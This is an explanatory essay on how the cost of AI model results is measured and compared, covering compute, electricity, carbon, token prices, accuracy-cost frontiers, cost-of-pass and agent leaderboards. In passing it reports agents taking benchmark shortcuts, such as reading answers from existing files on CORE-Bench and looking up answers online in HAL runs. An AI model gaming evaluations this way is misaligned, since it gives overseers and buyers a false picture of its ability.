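Suppose models A and B both score 96% on a test of 1,000 programming questions, 40 of which have wrong answer keys. The simplest explanation is that both models answered the 960 sound questions correctly and lost marks only on the faulty ones. If so, the test doesn't show the limit of either model's ability, and a buyer with questions of exactly this kind should choose A, because the whole test costs $2 with A and $100 with B.

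Now suppose the buyer needs a model to maintain large programs, and that each job uses 100 times as many tokens as a test question. An attempt costs 20 cents with A and $10 with B. Whenever the model fails, a programmer does the job for $50. If both models succeed on 90% of jobs, the average job costs $5.20 with A and $15 with B. If A succeeds on only half of the jobs and B still succeeds on 90%, the average with A rises to $25.20, and B is cheaper.

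The tie is compatible with either outcome, because the test has no sound questions that only one of the models can answer. The buyer can still work out from the cost figures that, at these prices, A is the better choice if it succeeds on more than about 70% of jobs. To find out whether it does, the buyer needs a test that resembles the work.

Flaws in a test can also make a model look efficient. A model that has memorized an answer from its training data does not have to work it out, so it may use very few tokens. If A answered only 930 of the sound questions correctly but matched the wrong answer key on 30 others, it would also score 96%, and its low cost would be a reason to suspect memorization.

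CORE-Bench had a similar problem. Nadgir and colleagues found 20 tasks in the original version that allowed shortcuts, such as reading the answer from an existing file instead of running the code. An agent that took these shortcuts would have seemed both accurate and inexpensive. The faults became apparent only after agents were good enough to exploit them, and the researchers fixed them before comparing costs.

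They also tested agents on 19 new tasks, mostly from fields such as physics and engineering that the original benchmark had not covered. The agents running on GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 tied again, with 17 correct answers each. This result is better evidence that the cheaper agent is good value than a more precise price would be. With so few tasks, though, the true success rate of either agent could be anywhere from about 69% to 97%.

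### Why people want to know the cost

People ask for cost figures for at least four reasons, and each calls for a different figure.

| Motive | Question | Figure needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access for poorer researchers | Could a small laboratory repeat this result or build on it? | Full development cost, including discarded experiments, and the hardware required |
| Environment | How much pollution did the model cause? | Total energy used, where the computation ran, and the resulting emissions |
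| Practical choice | Which model should do this job? | Current price and waiting time per task |
| Scientific comparison | Which method achieves more with the same computation? | Amount of computation, with scores at several budgets |

*Green AI* combined several of these motives. Schwartz and colleagues wanted any "inspired undergraduate with a laptop" to be able to do good research, and they also worried about carbon emissions. They recommended reporting the number of floating-point operations, which is suitable for comparing methods because it does not depend on a laboratory's hardware or location. Brown's *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* proposed, for the same purpose, that evaluators plot performance against compute instead of publishing a single number.

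Emissions, however, also depend heavily on location, because the same computation causes less pollution on a grid with cleaner electricity. In *Towards Climate Awareness in NLP Research*, Hershcovich, Bingler and colleagues (2022) checked 100 papers from a 2021 conference on language processing and found that 28% gave the duration of training, 3% gave the location, and none gave energy use or emissions. Researchers who followed the advice to count operations would still have left out most of what a climate assessment needs.

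Hershcovich and colleagues also warn against confusing efficiency with sustainability, because even efficient computation consumes resources and causes emissions. Growing use can outweigh a gain in efficiency. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reports that paid token use on OpenRouter grew 44-fold between early January and mid-November 2026, while the average price per token fell by 83%. If the energy needed per token had also fallen by 83%, total energy use would still have risen more than sevenfold.

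The reasons for reporting cost can favour different models. A large model with freely available weights may do badly on an environmental measure because training it takes enormous amounts of energy. But a laboratory with little money can adapt it without repeating the training, which is why Schwartz and colleagues count the release of trained models as a success for Green AI. A company can also halve the price buyers pay for the same model without changing the compute or emissions of its training.

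## What to count as cost

Evaluators can measure the cost of a score in at least eight ways, and a model's cost can be low by one measure and high by another.

| Measure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters | The adjustable numbers inside the model | How often the model uses each one |
| Compute (FLOP) | Additions and multiplications | Moving data in and out of memory, and how fast the hardware works |
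| Elapsed time | Seconds from start to finish | How many chips were working |
| Memory | Space for the parameters and for texts in progress | How long the hardware runs |
| Electricity | Energy, in joules or watt-hours | The source of the power, and the price of the hardware |
| Carbon | Greenhouse gases from generating the electricity and sometimes from making the hardware | Water use and other environmental damage |
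| Tokens | Pieces of text that the model reads and writes | How much work each token takes |
| Money | The price that a user pays | How much of the price reflects resource use |

Most of these measures can cover training, inference or both, so a published figure needs to specify which.

### Why *Green AI* preferred FLOP

Schwartz and colleagues preferred FLOP in 2019 because the count does not vary between laboratories. Carbon emissions, electricity use and elapsed time all vary. The last two depend on the hardware, and elapsed time also changes when other programs share the machine. The number of parameters is the same everywhere, but a model can do more work than its parameter count suggests, as the language model ALBERT does.

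A FLOP count avoids these problems because researchers can calculate it from the model's design. Asperti, Evangelista and Marzolla (2021), in *Dissecting FLOPs along input dimensions for GreenAI cost estimations*, explain the basic step. Multiplying two lists of n numbers item by item and adding up the results takes n multiplications and n − 1 additions, or 2n − 1 operations. Neural networks consist largely of such sums. For a dense language model, which uses all its parameters for every token, *Position* (2026) gives a rule of about two operations per parameter per token:

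FLOP ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 30 billion parameters needs about 60 billion operations per token. This estimate leaves out the work of comparing each token with earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. Some researchers count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, which halves the total.

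Schwartz and colleagues acknowledged two limits of counting FLOPs. The count ignores memory, which can add to both energy use and expense. The count also depends on how programmers implement the model, since two programs for the same model can do very different amounts of work. But they believed the count was closely tied to energy use and running time, and later studies tested that belief.

### When the measures disagree

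*The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) compared three kinds of Transformer. A standard Transformer has separate parameters for each layer. A Universal Transformer reuses the same parameters in every layer. A Switch Transformer has many more parameters but uses only a small share of them for each token. The Universal Transformer performed well and the Switch Transformer poorly for a given number of parameters, but the order reversed for a given amount of compute.

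In another example, from computer vision, the version of a model with the most parameters needed the least compute and time. A Vision Transformer cuts a picture into square patches and processes each patch like a token. Enlarging the patches from 8 pixels across to 64 raised one model's parameter count from 86.5 million to 95.3 million. But it also left far fewer patches to process, so compute fell from 78.5 billion operations per picture to 0.93 billion, and running time fell from 7.17 milliseconds to 0.11.

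Network layers that need the same amount of compute can take very different amounts of time to run. Asperti and colleagues timed several layers that each needed 328 million operations. On the same graphics processing unit (GPU), one layer took 6.4 milliseconds and another took 0.45. A GPU does many calculations at once, and it can divide some layers into parallel work more easily than others.

Reducing the number of operations can even make a model slower. In *The Framework Tax*, Fernandez, Kahn and colleagues (2023) tested the Funnel Transformer, which progressively shortens its internal representation of a text. It needs 42% fewer operations than BERT for similar accuracy, yet it took longer to run. The shortening adds steps, and the software takes a fixed time to send each step to the GPU. With small inputs, the GPU finishes each step before the next one arrives, so a faster GPU doesn't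 help. BERT processed single examples more slowly on an A100 than on the older V100, although the A100's peak speed was 2.75 times as high.

These results are partly dated because the models were small by current standards. Fernandez and colleagues also found that the choice of software made little difference to speed once the GPU processed more than 16 examples at once. Large AI providers routinely process many requests together (batching), so the delay described in the paper matters most to people running small models for a few users.

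Batching also means that speed needs two measures. Throughput is the number of examples or tokens processed per second, and latency is the time one request takes. Dehghani and colleagues illustrate this with a system that processes 100 examples together in one second. Its throughput is 100 examples per second, but each user waits one second. A company with a large backlog of documents cares mainly about throughput, whereas someone talking to a voice assistant notices latency.

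### Measuring electricity

Recent studies have measured electricity directly. Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, ran 86 downloadable models on seven benchmarks and recorded the energy their GPUs used. Models that wrote more tokens generally used more energy, but ranking models by token count ordered 18% to 24% of pairs incorrectly by energy use. Two Gemma models from Google wrote nearly the same number of tokens, yet one used 23 times as much energy as the other. The number of parameters a model uses per token predicted energy use even less well than token count did.

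The study also weakens the 2019 objection that electricity use depends too much on hardware. Changing the hardware multiplied a model's energy use by between 0.5 and 2.2, but barely changed the ranking of models (rank correlation 0.99). Evaluators can therefore compare models fairly by electricity use if they test them all on the same hardware under the same conditions.

Batch size is one of the conditions that matter most. Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Where Do the Joules Go?* that larger batches could cut energy per token by a factor of three to five. Batch size can also change which model uses less energy. They tested two versions of the model Qwen 3 235B, one storing its numbers in 8 bits and the other in 16. The 8-bit version used more energy with batches of 8 or 16 requests but less with batches of 32 or more.

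Chung and colleagues also measured a smaller model, Qwen 3 32B, in ordinary conversation and while reasoning through problems:

| Measure | Conversation | Problem solving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average tokens written | 627 | 7,035 |
| Largest batch | 512 | 128 |
| GPU energy per token | 0.151 J | 0.312 J |
| GPU energy per response | 95 J | 2,192 J |

The reasoning answers were 11 times as long but used 23 times as much energy. Longer texts take up more memory, so the GPU could handle fewer requests at once, and generating each token took about twice as much energy. A cost estimate that assumed the same energy for every token would miss about half the difference.

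*Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) found no such increase. Turning reasoning on made a model write 75% more tokens on competition mathematics problems, but energy per token changed by less than 0.4%. The GPU in that study used about 17.5 joules per token, more than 50 times as much as in the tests of Qwen 3 32B. Both results may be due to the GPU handling only one problem at a time, which meant that longer answers could not displace other requests.

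### Chip or data centre

Energy figures also depend on the system boundary, meaning which equipment the measurement includes. Yang and Armour counted only the GPUs, as did Chung and colleagues. *Where Does the Energy Go?* measured the whole computer and found that the GPU used 58.8% of the energy. A data centre also needs power for cooling and for spare machines kept ready for surges in demand.

In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) reported that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) in May 2025. The AI chips used 0.14 Wh, the computers around them 0.06, idle machines 0.02, and cooling and other overheads 0.02. Counting only the chips in the most efficient tenth of Google's data centres lowered the figure to 0.10 Wh. Neither figure includes training, the user's device or the internet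 connection.

Other published figures look similar. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave 0.34 Wh for an average ChatGPT query. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, estimated a median of 0.31 Wh for large models. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Altman did not explain what his figure covered, and an average can be well above a median. Google's "median" is also unusual, because the company ranked its models by average energy per prompt and used the average for the model that served the middle prompt.

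Tests under unrealistic conditions can give much higher energy figures. Oviedo and colleagues compare three measurements of Llama 3.1 70B, adjusted to the same number format. The results were 0.04 and 0.05 Wh per query in the two tests that served many requests together, and about 1 Wh in the one that handled a single request at a time.

A figure for a typical query is also a poor guide to the cost of a benchmark, whose questions may need much longer answers. When Oviedo and colleagues raised the median answer from 300 tokens to 5,000, their energy estimate rose from 0.31 Wh to 3.91 Wh. In *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, Garland and Heneghan (2026) modelled AI use at Australian universities and estimated that the most demanding 10% of requests used about 60% of the energy. One visible prompt can also set off several hidden calls to a model. In their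 model, multiplying a typical figure by the number of prompts therefore underestimated the total by a factor of 3.4. That factor depends on the mix of tasks they assumed. Evaluators can avoid the problem by metering the benchmark itself, as Yang and Armour did.

Converting electricity use into carbon emissions also requires choosing whether to credit a company for the clean energy it buys. In 2024 the grids that supplied Google's data centres emitted an average of 345 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour, or 94 grams after Google credited itself for its clean energy purchases. The electricity for a 0.24 Wh prompt therefore accounts for 0.083 grams at the first rate or 0.023 grams at the second. Elsworth and colleagues use the lower figure and add 0.010 grams, mostly for making the hardware. Rojahn and Grum (2025), in a review also titled *Green AI*, found that cloud companies'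 emissions reports use different methods and often omit water, so customers cannot easily compare them.

### Why money replaced FLOP for closed models

The developer of a closed model usually keeps its size and design secret and runs it in private data centres, so outsiders cannot calculate its compute or directly measure its energy use. *Token Arena* (2026), which compares commercial AI services, estimates their energy use from the rated power of the chips, the speed of the service and an assumed level of use. Customers know how many tokens the provider billed them for and how much they paid, so money has become the practical measure for these models.

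A price reflects business decisions as well as resource use. It may include a profit margin on top of the cost of chips, power and staff. Or a company may try to win customers by charging less than its answers cost to produce and letting investors cover the loss. Buyers cannot tell which from a price list. GPT-6 Astra has a higher token price than GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, but the difference could come from compute, margin or both.

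Discounts complicate the comparison further. If many requests begin with the same instructions, a provider can store the results of processing that text and reuse them. This is called caching, and it saves computation. Providers often charge less for cached tokens, and *Token Arena* tracks them separately from ordinary input and output. A lower price for bulk requests may also reflect a saving, if the provider runs them on chips that would otherwise be idle, or it may just be meant to attract large customers.

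Falling prices therefore don't prove that models use fewer resources. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) lists six reasons why tokens have become cheaper, and two of them reduce the dollar cost without reducing energy use.

### Studying a method or choosing a product

Whether these features of prices are a problem depends on what the cost figure is for. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes model evaluation, in which researchers study what makes a model better, from downstream evaluation, in which companies decide what to use in their products.

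Kapoor and colleagues advise researchers to avoid measuring cost in dollars. Prices change over time, which makes old and new results hard to compare, and a large provider may charge less because of its size. If two models were trained with the same amount of compute, a difference in accuracy is more likely to come from their design or data. Buyers, however, need costs in dollars because they benefit from a price cut whatever its cause.

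A model's active parameters, the ones it uses for each token, can mislead buyers about cost. The French company Mistral makes Mixtral models, which are mixtures of experts and use only some of their parameters for each token. When Mistral released Mixtral 8x22B, it published a chart that used active parameters to represent cost. On that chart, the older Mixtral 8x7B appeared to cost about the same as Llama 2 13B. Kapoor and colleagues found that in June 2024 Mixtral 8x7B cost twice as much as Llama 2 13B on Anyscale, a company that sold access to both.

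Active parameters do predict some savings. *TokenPowerBench* (2025) found that Mixtral 8x7B used about as much energy per token as a dense model with 8 billion parameters. But the inactive parameters still take up memory, because the next token may use them. Chung and colleagues found that a Qwen model with 22 billion active parameters out of 235 billion used more energy per token than a dense model with 32 billion, because it had to run on more GPUs. Memory could explain part of Mixtral's higher price, although Anyscale may have had commercial reasons too.

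Comparing models at equal compute can also be unfair. Dehghani and colleagues describe a study that shrank BERT to 20 million parameters to match the compute of a new model with 425 million. BERT may have lost because it was too small to do the task well. They recommend reporting every available measure instead of relying on one.

Researchers who study closed models cannot match compute directly, but they can compare methods on the same model by counting tokens. If one prompting method matches another's accuracy with half the tokens, it almost certainly uses less compute. Comparing token counts across different models is much less reliable, as the two Gemma models show.

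A test's format can also mislead buyers about cost. NovelQA asks all its questions about a novel at once, so a model has to read the book only once. Real users would probably ask one question at a time. Kapoor and colleagues compared a model that reads the entire novel with a system that looks up relevant passages, and found them about equally accurate. The look-up system cost half as much in NovelQA's format, but less than a twentieth as much when the questions came separately. Caching could narrow that gap, because the provider would not have to process the book again for each question.

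### The cost of 1,000 answers

Suppose a dense model with 30 billion parameters reads 1,000 tokens and writes 2,000 for each answer. It runs on one chip that draws 1,000 watts and works on 200 answers at a time. Each answer takes 72 seconds, so 1,000 answers take five rounds, or 6 minutes. The provider charges $0.50 per million tokens read and $2 per million written. The table's data centre and carbon figures use Google's ratio of total energy to chip energy, about 1.72, and its 2024 emission rates.

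| Measure | Figure for 1,000 answers | Question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters | 30 billion | How large is the model? |
| Memory | 150 GB (60 for the parameters, 90 for texts in progress) | What hardware can run it? |
| Tokens | 1 million read, 2 million written | What would the same work cost at other prices? |
| Compute | 1.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | Does one method need less calculation than another? |
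| Latency | 72 seconds per answer | How long does a user wait? |
| Total time | 6 minutes on one chip | How many chips does a given workload need? |
| Electricity, chip only | 100 Wh | How efficiently does the model run on this chip? |
| Electricity, whole data centre | 172 Wh | How much power does the service need? |
| Carbon, local grid | 59 g | What are the emissions at the grid's average rate? |
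| Carbon, after clean energy purchases | 16 g | What emissions would the company report? |
| Money | $4.50 | What does the buyer pay? |

If renting the chip costs $5 an hour, including electricity, the provider spends 50 cents on those 6 minutes. The other $4 has to cover idle machines, staff, model development and any profit, and the buyer cannot see how much goes to each.

If the provider handled one answer at a time instead of 200, the model would process the same tokens with the same compute and less memory. Each user would probably get an answer sooner, but the chip would take far longer to finish all 1,000 answers and use several times as much electricity.

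## Comparing systems on accuracy and cost together

Evaluators can compare systems on accuracy and cost without first deciding how much accuracy is worth. They plot each system's accuracy against its cost. One system dominates another if it is at least as accurate, costs no more, and is better on at least one of the two. The systems that no other system dominates make up the Pareto frontier. A buyer who cares only about accuracy and cost has no reason to choose a system that is not on the frontier.

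Suppose system A scores 80% at $1 per task, B scores 96% at $9, and C scores 86% at $5. None of them dominates another, because each more accurate system is also more expensive. But a buyer could toss a coin for each task to choose between A and B. The average score would be 88% and the average cost $5, which is 2 points better than C at the same cost. Sending a random three eighths of the tasks to B and the rest to A would match C's 86% at $4 per task.

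If a share q of the tasks goes to B, the averages are:

accuracy = 80 + 16q

cost = 1 + 8q

As q rises from 0 to 1, these averages trace a straight line on the chart from A to B. For any system below the line, some mixture of A and B is more accurate at the same cost, so *AI Agents That Matter* leaves such systems off the frontier. The remaining frontier is called convex because the area beneath it has no dents. Along this frontier, each extra dollar buys no more accuracy than the one before. Between A and B, an extra $8 per task buys 16 points of accuracy, which works out to $50 for each additional correct answer.

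Mixing A and B works only on average, over many tasks. Someone with a single important task gets either A or B, and may reasonably prefer C to a random choice between them. Researchers who study methods also have little use for the mixture. If C uses a new idea that nobody has refined yet, it may interest them more than A and B, even though a buyer should ignore it.

A buyer who can check answers can do much better than choosing between A and B at random. Suppose the buyer sends every task to A, then sends B only the 20% that A gets wrong. The average cost per task is $1 plus a fifth of $9, or $2.80. The buyer gets a correct answer whenever either system can produce one, so the score is at least B's 96%. The saving requires a cheap and reliable check.

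### The HumanEval experiment

Kapoor and colleagues tested this kind of strategy in April 2024 on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems. Several research teams had reported record scores with agents that wrote code, ran it against example tests and tried to repair it if it failed. The teams credited their results to debugging, planning and reflection. But these agents call a model many times per problem, and extra attempts alone can raise a score.

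The experiment covered three published agents. LDB debugs the program, LATS searches through alternative ways of writing it, and Reflexion has the model comment on its mistakes before trying again. Kapoor and colleagues compared them with three much simpler strategies:

- Retry asks the same model again, up to five attempts in all, until its code passes the example tests.
- Warming does the same but raises the temperature, a setting that makes the model's output more random, from 0 to 0.5 over the five attempts.
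- Escalation starts with the small model Llama 3 8B and moves to GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and finally GPT-4 as long as the tests fail.

They ran every system five times on all 164 problems and averaged the results. The table lists the main systems in order of cost. LDB can use one model to write code and another to debug it, so it appears twice.

| System | Accuracy | Cost of the whole test |
| --- | --- | --- |
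| GPT-3.5 alone | 73.9% | $0.05 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |
| GPT-4 alone | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| LDB with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | 91.0% | $2.19 |
| Warming with GPT-4 | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Retry with GPT-4 | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Reflexion with GPT-4 | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LDB with GPT-4 only | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| LATS with GPT-4 | 88.0% | $134.50 |

No published agent was significantly more accurate than warming. LATS cost 55 times as much as warming and solved fewer problems than either warming or GPT-4 on its own. This cost ratio does not depend much on prices at the time, because almost all of the money in both cases was spent on calls to GPT-4.

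GPT-4 alone is a real example of system C. No other system in the experiment was both cheaper and more accurate than it. But a mixture of escalation and warming with the same cost of $1.93 would be more accurate, scoring about 91%, so GPT-4 alone is not on the convex frontier.

On raw averages alone, the GPT-4 version of LDB would also be on the frontier, because it scored 0.1 points higher than warming. That difference is a sixth of one problem, and LDB cost 2.6 times as much. A score of 93% on 164 problems has a standard error of about 2 points, and repeated runs remove only part of it, so the difference could be due to chance. Kapoor and colleagues therefore exclude a system only if another is significantly better, and treat differences this small as ties.

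GPT-4's training data may have included HumanEval's problems, so Kapoor and colleagues repeated the experiment with versions of the OpenAI models from June 2023, when the problems had had less time to enter the training data. The scores were mostly a little lower, but the pattern was the same. Warming scored 90.6% for $3.88, while LATS scored 83.5% for $360.

HumanEval is now saturated, and the models in the experiment are several generations old. Even in 2024, the benchmark was poorly suited to showing the benefits of a clever agent. If GPT-4 alone solves 90% of the problems, even a perfect method can add only 10 percentage points, and five plain attempts gain a good part of that. Kapoor and colleagues accept that planning and reflection may help on harder tasks, such as those in SWE-bench. So the experiment does not show that elaborate agents are useless, and its accuracy-cost frontier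 has no value to a buyer today.

A research team that reports a higher score from a new agent still has to show that simply making repeated attempts at the same cost would not have scored as well. Without that comparison, even readers who don't care about money cannot tell whether the gain came from the new idea or from the extra attempts.

Designers can also optimize an agent for accuracy and cost together. Kapoor and colleagues did so on HotPotQA, whose questions require information from more than one Wikipedia article. A common way to improve an agent is to include worked examples in its instructions, but the model then has to read them with every question, which uses more tokens. Their program searched for the examples and settings that kept accuracy high with the fewest tokens. Compared with standard ways of choosing examples, this cut the cost per question by 53% for GPT-3.5 and 41%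 for Llama 3 70B on 200 test questions, at similar accuracy. They estimated that the savings covered the one-time cost of the search after 1,350 questions.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison from one easy benchmark to nine harder ones. The leaderboard, HAL, covers programming, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. The team tested nine models, some at more than one level of reasoning effort, and often with more than one scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. The 21,730 task attempts cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. A shared program ran the agents on hundreds of virtual machines at once and recorded every token, so that the costs were comparable.

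The most expensive run was on the frontier in only one of the nine benchmarks, where it was also the most accurate. In each of the other eight, a cheaper run scored at least as well, which kept the most expensive run off the frontier.

In 21 of 36 comparisons, a higher reasoning setting left accuracy unchanged or lowered it. Many of these differences may be due to chance, since some of the benchmarks are small. SWE-bench Verified Mini has only 50 tasks, so one task is worth 2 percentage points. The comparisons are therefore better evidence that extra reasoning often brings no visible gain than that it lowers accuracy.

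On a typical benchmark, fewer than a third of the models were on the frontier. Gemini 2.0 Flash was there most often, on seven of the nine benchmarks, followed by GPT-5 and the low setting of o4-mini with four each. Gemini's record needs careful interpretation because it had the lowest token prices. On an ordinary Pareto chart, the cheapest system is always on the frontier, however inaccurate it is, because no other system costs less. HAL's charts make it harder for a cheap, inaccurate system to reach the frontier by adding a point for doing nothing, which scores 0% at no cost. A system that scores 30% for 50 cents is then off the frontier if another scores 80% for $1, because a buyer could use the better system on half the tasks, skip the rest, and score 40% for the same 50 cents.

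The frontier also depended on whether the team measured dollars or tokens. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the token frontier for three of the eight benchmarks it was tested on, but on the dollar frontier for only one. Its input tokens cost 12 times as much as GPT-5's, and its output tokens cost 7.5 times as much. A price cut can also move a model onto the dollar frontier immediately, and the price of OpenAI's o3 had fallen by 80% since its release.

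By late 2026, according to Princeton University's *HAL* website, the number of attempts had grown to 26,597. These pairs come from its lists of the three best agents on each benchmark, and the costs are for the whole test:

| Benchmark | Cheaper agent | More expensive agent | Cost ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | o4-mini Low: 9.2%, $1.74 | o3 with tools: 9.2%, $111.11 | 64 |
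| Online Mind2Web (web browsing) | GPT-5 with SeeAct: 42.3%, $171.07 | Claude Sonnet 4 with Browser-Use: 40.0%, $1,577.26 | 9.2 |
| TAU-bench Airline (customer service) | o4-mini High: 56.0%, $11.36 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 56.0%, $42.11 | 3.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (programming) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 High: 72.0%, $463.90 | Claude Opus 4.1: 68.0%, $1,351.35 | 2.9 |

The comparison of two agents on SciCode resembles the HumanEval result, but it used newer models and a test on which they solved very few problems. The cheaper agent only prompted the model for an answer, while the other used tools.

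It is less clear how much of a gap between two agents comes from the scaffold and how much from the model. Kapoor and colleagues offer the Online Mind2Web pair as an example of how a scaffold can affect cost, but those two agents also used different models. A clean test would vary only the scaffold or only the model.

Results on CORE-Bench show that the scaffold can matter a great deal on hard tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 did far better with Anthropic's Claude Code than with the earlier scaffold. With Claude Code, it scored 77.8% by automatic grading and 95.5% after manual corrections to the grading, and the Princeton University team declared the benchmark solved. The run cost $87, whereas the older Claude Opus 4.1 with the earlier scaffold cost $412 and scored 51.1%. The newer combination was both more accurate and cheaper, which qualifies the HumanEval finding.

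HAL is no longer a guide to current models because the team has stopped adding new ones while it works on measuring reliability, meaning how consistently and safely agents behave. The top entries on every list are from 2025. Cost had already limited HAL's coverage. The team left Claude Opus 4.1 out of Online Mind2Web because it expected the runs to cost about $20,000, half as much as all the other runs together.

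A point on the chart can also be misleading if the run behind it was flawed. The team searched its records with the help of a language model and found eight cases in which agents had looked up a benchmark's answers online. After paying for runs with one TAU-bench scaffold, the team also found that the scaffold's examples included real test items, so it discarded those runs.

### Ratios and exchange rates

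A frontier can leave a buyer with several candidates, and leaderboards rank systems in order, so people have looked for a single number that combines accuracy and cost. The obvious one is accuracy divided by cost, but it can favor a very cheap system that does no better than chance. A, with 80% for $1, scores 80 points per dollar, and B, with 96% for $9, scores about 11. A program that always picks the first of four options gets about 25% right. If it costs a tenth of a cent per question, it scores 25,000 points per dollar.

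The same problem appears in the HumanEval results, where guessing plays no part. GPT-3.5 alone scored roughly 40 times as many points per dollar as warming, although it failed more than a quarter of the problems. Subtracting the random-guessing score before dividing by cost helps only a little, because a model that scores 26% on the four-option test for a tenth of a cent would still get 1,000 points per dollar, compared with 55 for A.

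A weighted score avoids this by subtracting cost instead of dividing by it:

score = accuracy − λ × cost

Here λ is an exchange rate, in points of accuracy per dollar. A and B tie when λ is 2, B wins when it is lower, and A wins when it is higher. A rate of 2 points per dollar means valuing a correct answer at $50, which is also the slope of the line between A and B.

System C, with 86% for $5, never ranks first, because it beats A only if λ is below 1.5 and B only if λ is above 2.5. It therefore lies below the line on the chart, since a convex frontier consists of the systems that rank first at some exchange rate. Readers can use the frontier to find the top system at whatever rate they choose.

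Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced a more elaborate weighted score, Dynascore, in 2021 for the evaluation platform Dynabench. It combines accuracy with speed, memory use, fairness and robustness. It puts these measures on one scale by estimating, from the models on the leaderboard, how much each one usually changes when accuracy changes by one point. Users can change the weights.

Designers who estimate the exchange rate between accuracy and cost from the listed models do not have to choose one themselves. However, the estimated rate reflects what accuracy costs among those models, while a buyer needs to know what accuracy is worth in a particular job. Because the rate depends on which models are listed, adding a model can also change the order of two others. Letting users adjust the weights solves much of this, but users who set their own weights no longer share a common ranking, which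 was the reason for having a single number.

### The cost of a correct answer

*Cost-of-Pass* (2025) proposes a number with a more concrete meaning, the expected cost of getting one correct solution to a problem. If one attempt costs C on average and succeeds with probability R, a user needs 1/R attempts on average, so:

cost-of-pass = C / R

If A and B have their usual success rates on a given problem, a correct answer costs $1.25 from A and $9.38 from B. A model that can never solve the problem has an infinite cost-of-pass, because no amount of spending would produce a correct answer.

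For a single problem, the cost per correct answer is the inverse of the ratio of accuracy to cost, so it ranks systems in the same order. The program that always picks the first option would have to be changed slightly, because repeating the same guess doesn't help, but one that guesses at random would produce a correct answer for 0.4 cents on average. That figure is fair only if the user can find out for free which guess is right, since otherwise they have no way to choose among the guesses.

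Checking usually costs something, and that cost can reverse the ranking. If a person has to check every attempt at $5 a check, a correct answer costs $7.50 with A, $14.58 with B and about $20 with the random guesser, which is now the most expensive of the three. If a check costs more than $39, B becomes cheaper than A because it needs fewer checks per correct answer. Many businesses are in this position because an expert's time costs far more than running the model.

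Automatic checks can also be wrong. Escalation, which tries cheaper models first and GPT-4 last, scored 85.0% on HumanEval, below the 89.6% of GPT-4 alone. Kapoor and colleagues explain that cheaper models sometimes wrote code that passed the example tests, so the problem never reached GPT-4, and the code then failed the final tests.

The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, with the same chance of success each time. A model that misreads a problem may misread it on every attempt. For this reason *Cost-of-Pass* defines the measure for one problem at a time, and applying it to a benchmark's average score can give a badly wrong result. If a model solves one problem 99% of the time and another 1% of the time, at $1 per attempt, its average success rate is 50%, which suggests $2 per correct answer. But a correct answer costs about $1 on the first problem and $100 on the second,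 an average of about $50.50.

Measuring each problem separately takes many attempts. A model with a 30% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will still fail eight times in a row about 6% of the time. An evaluator who stopped after those eight failures would record an infinite cost for a problem the model can solve, on average, for a few times the price of one attempt.

Some attempts cannot be repeated. Kapoor and colleagues found agents in HAL's records that used the wrong credit card to book a flight. The benchmark scores that failure as zero, the same as declining to answer, and cost-of-pass would only add the price of another try. Neither measure counts the mistaken charge, which matters more to the card's owner than the price of the tokens.

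### Artificial Analysis's cost per task

The best-known current figures come from Artificial Analysis, which reports the cost of a single attempt next to its Intelligence Index and does not merge the two. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* plots the index against cost per task and draws the frontier through the points, much as ARC Prize does for its puzzle tests. The calculation starts with what each benchmark in the index costs to run. It includes what the model reads, the reasoning it writes, its final answers, and the storing and reuse of text in a cache. The company divides that cost by the number of tasks and then averages across benchmarks, using the same weights as the index:

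cost per task = sum of (index weight × cost of benchmark / number of tasks)

Long tasks dominate a weighted average of cost per task. Suppose a question from HLE-Diamond costs 10 cents and a business project from AA-Briefcase costs $10. With weights of 10% and 15%, the question adds 1 cent to the average and the project adds $1.50. Coding, scientific work in a terminal and office tasks with many steps make up most of the index, so the average is of little use to a buyer with short factual questions.

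An agent rereads the same instructions and files at every step, and how much of that text is still in the cache varies from run to run. Artificial Analysis therefore combines the provider's token counts with regular measurements of how often a model's cache works in practice. The resulting cost estimate is closer to what a customer would pay than the bill for one test run.

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored one index point lower than the company's larger GPT-6 Astra and cost $0.72 per task instead of $3.26, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026). GPT-6.1 Sol was also 31% cheaper per task than GPT-6 Sol, released a week earlier, although it generated about 10% to 30% more tokens and the basic prices were the same. The cost fell partly because OpenAI raised the discount for cached text from 90% to 95%, which halved the price of a cached token.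 The newer model may also have processed less input text per task.

The next version, GPT-6.2 Sol, closed the remaining gap with GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put both at 57 in November, with Sol costing about 15% as much per task. That is a nearly sevenfold saving for a buyer who needs that level of general ability and whose work is similar to the index's tasks.

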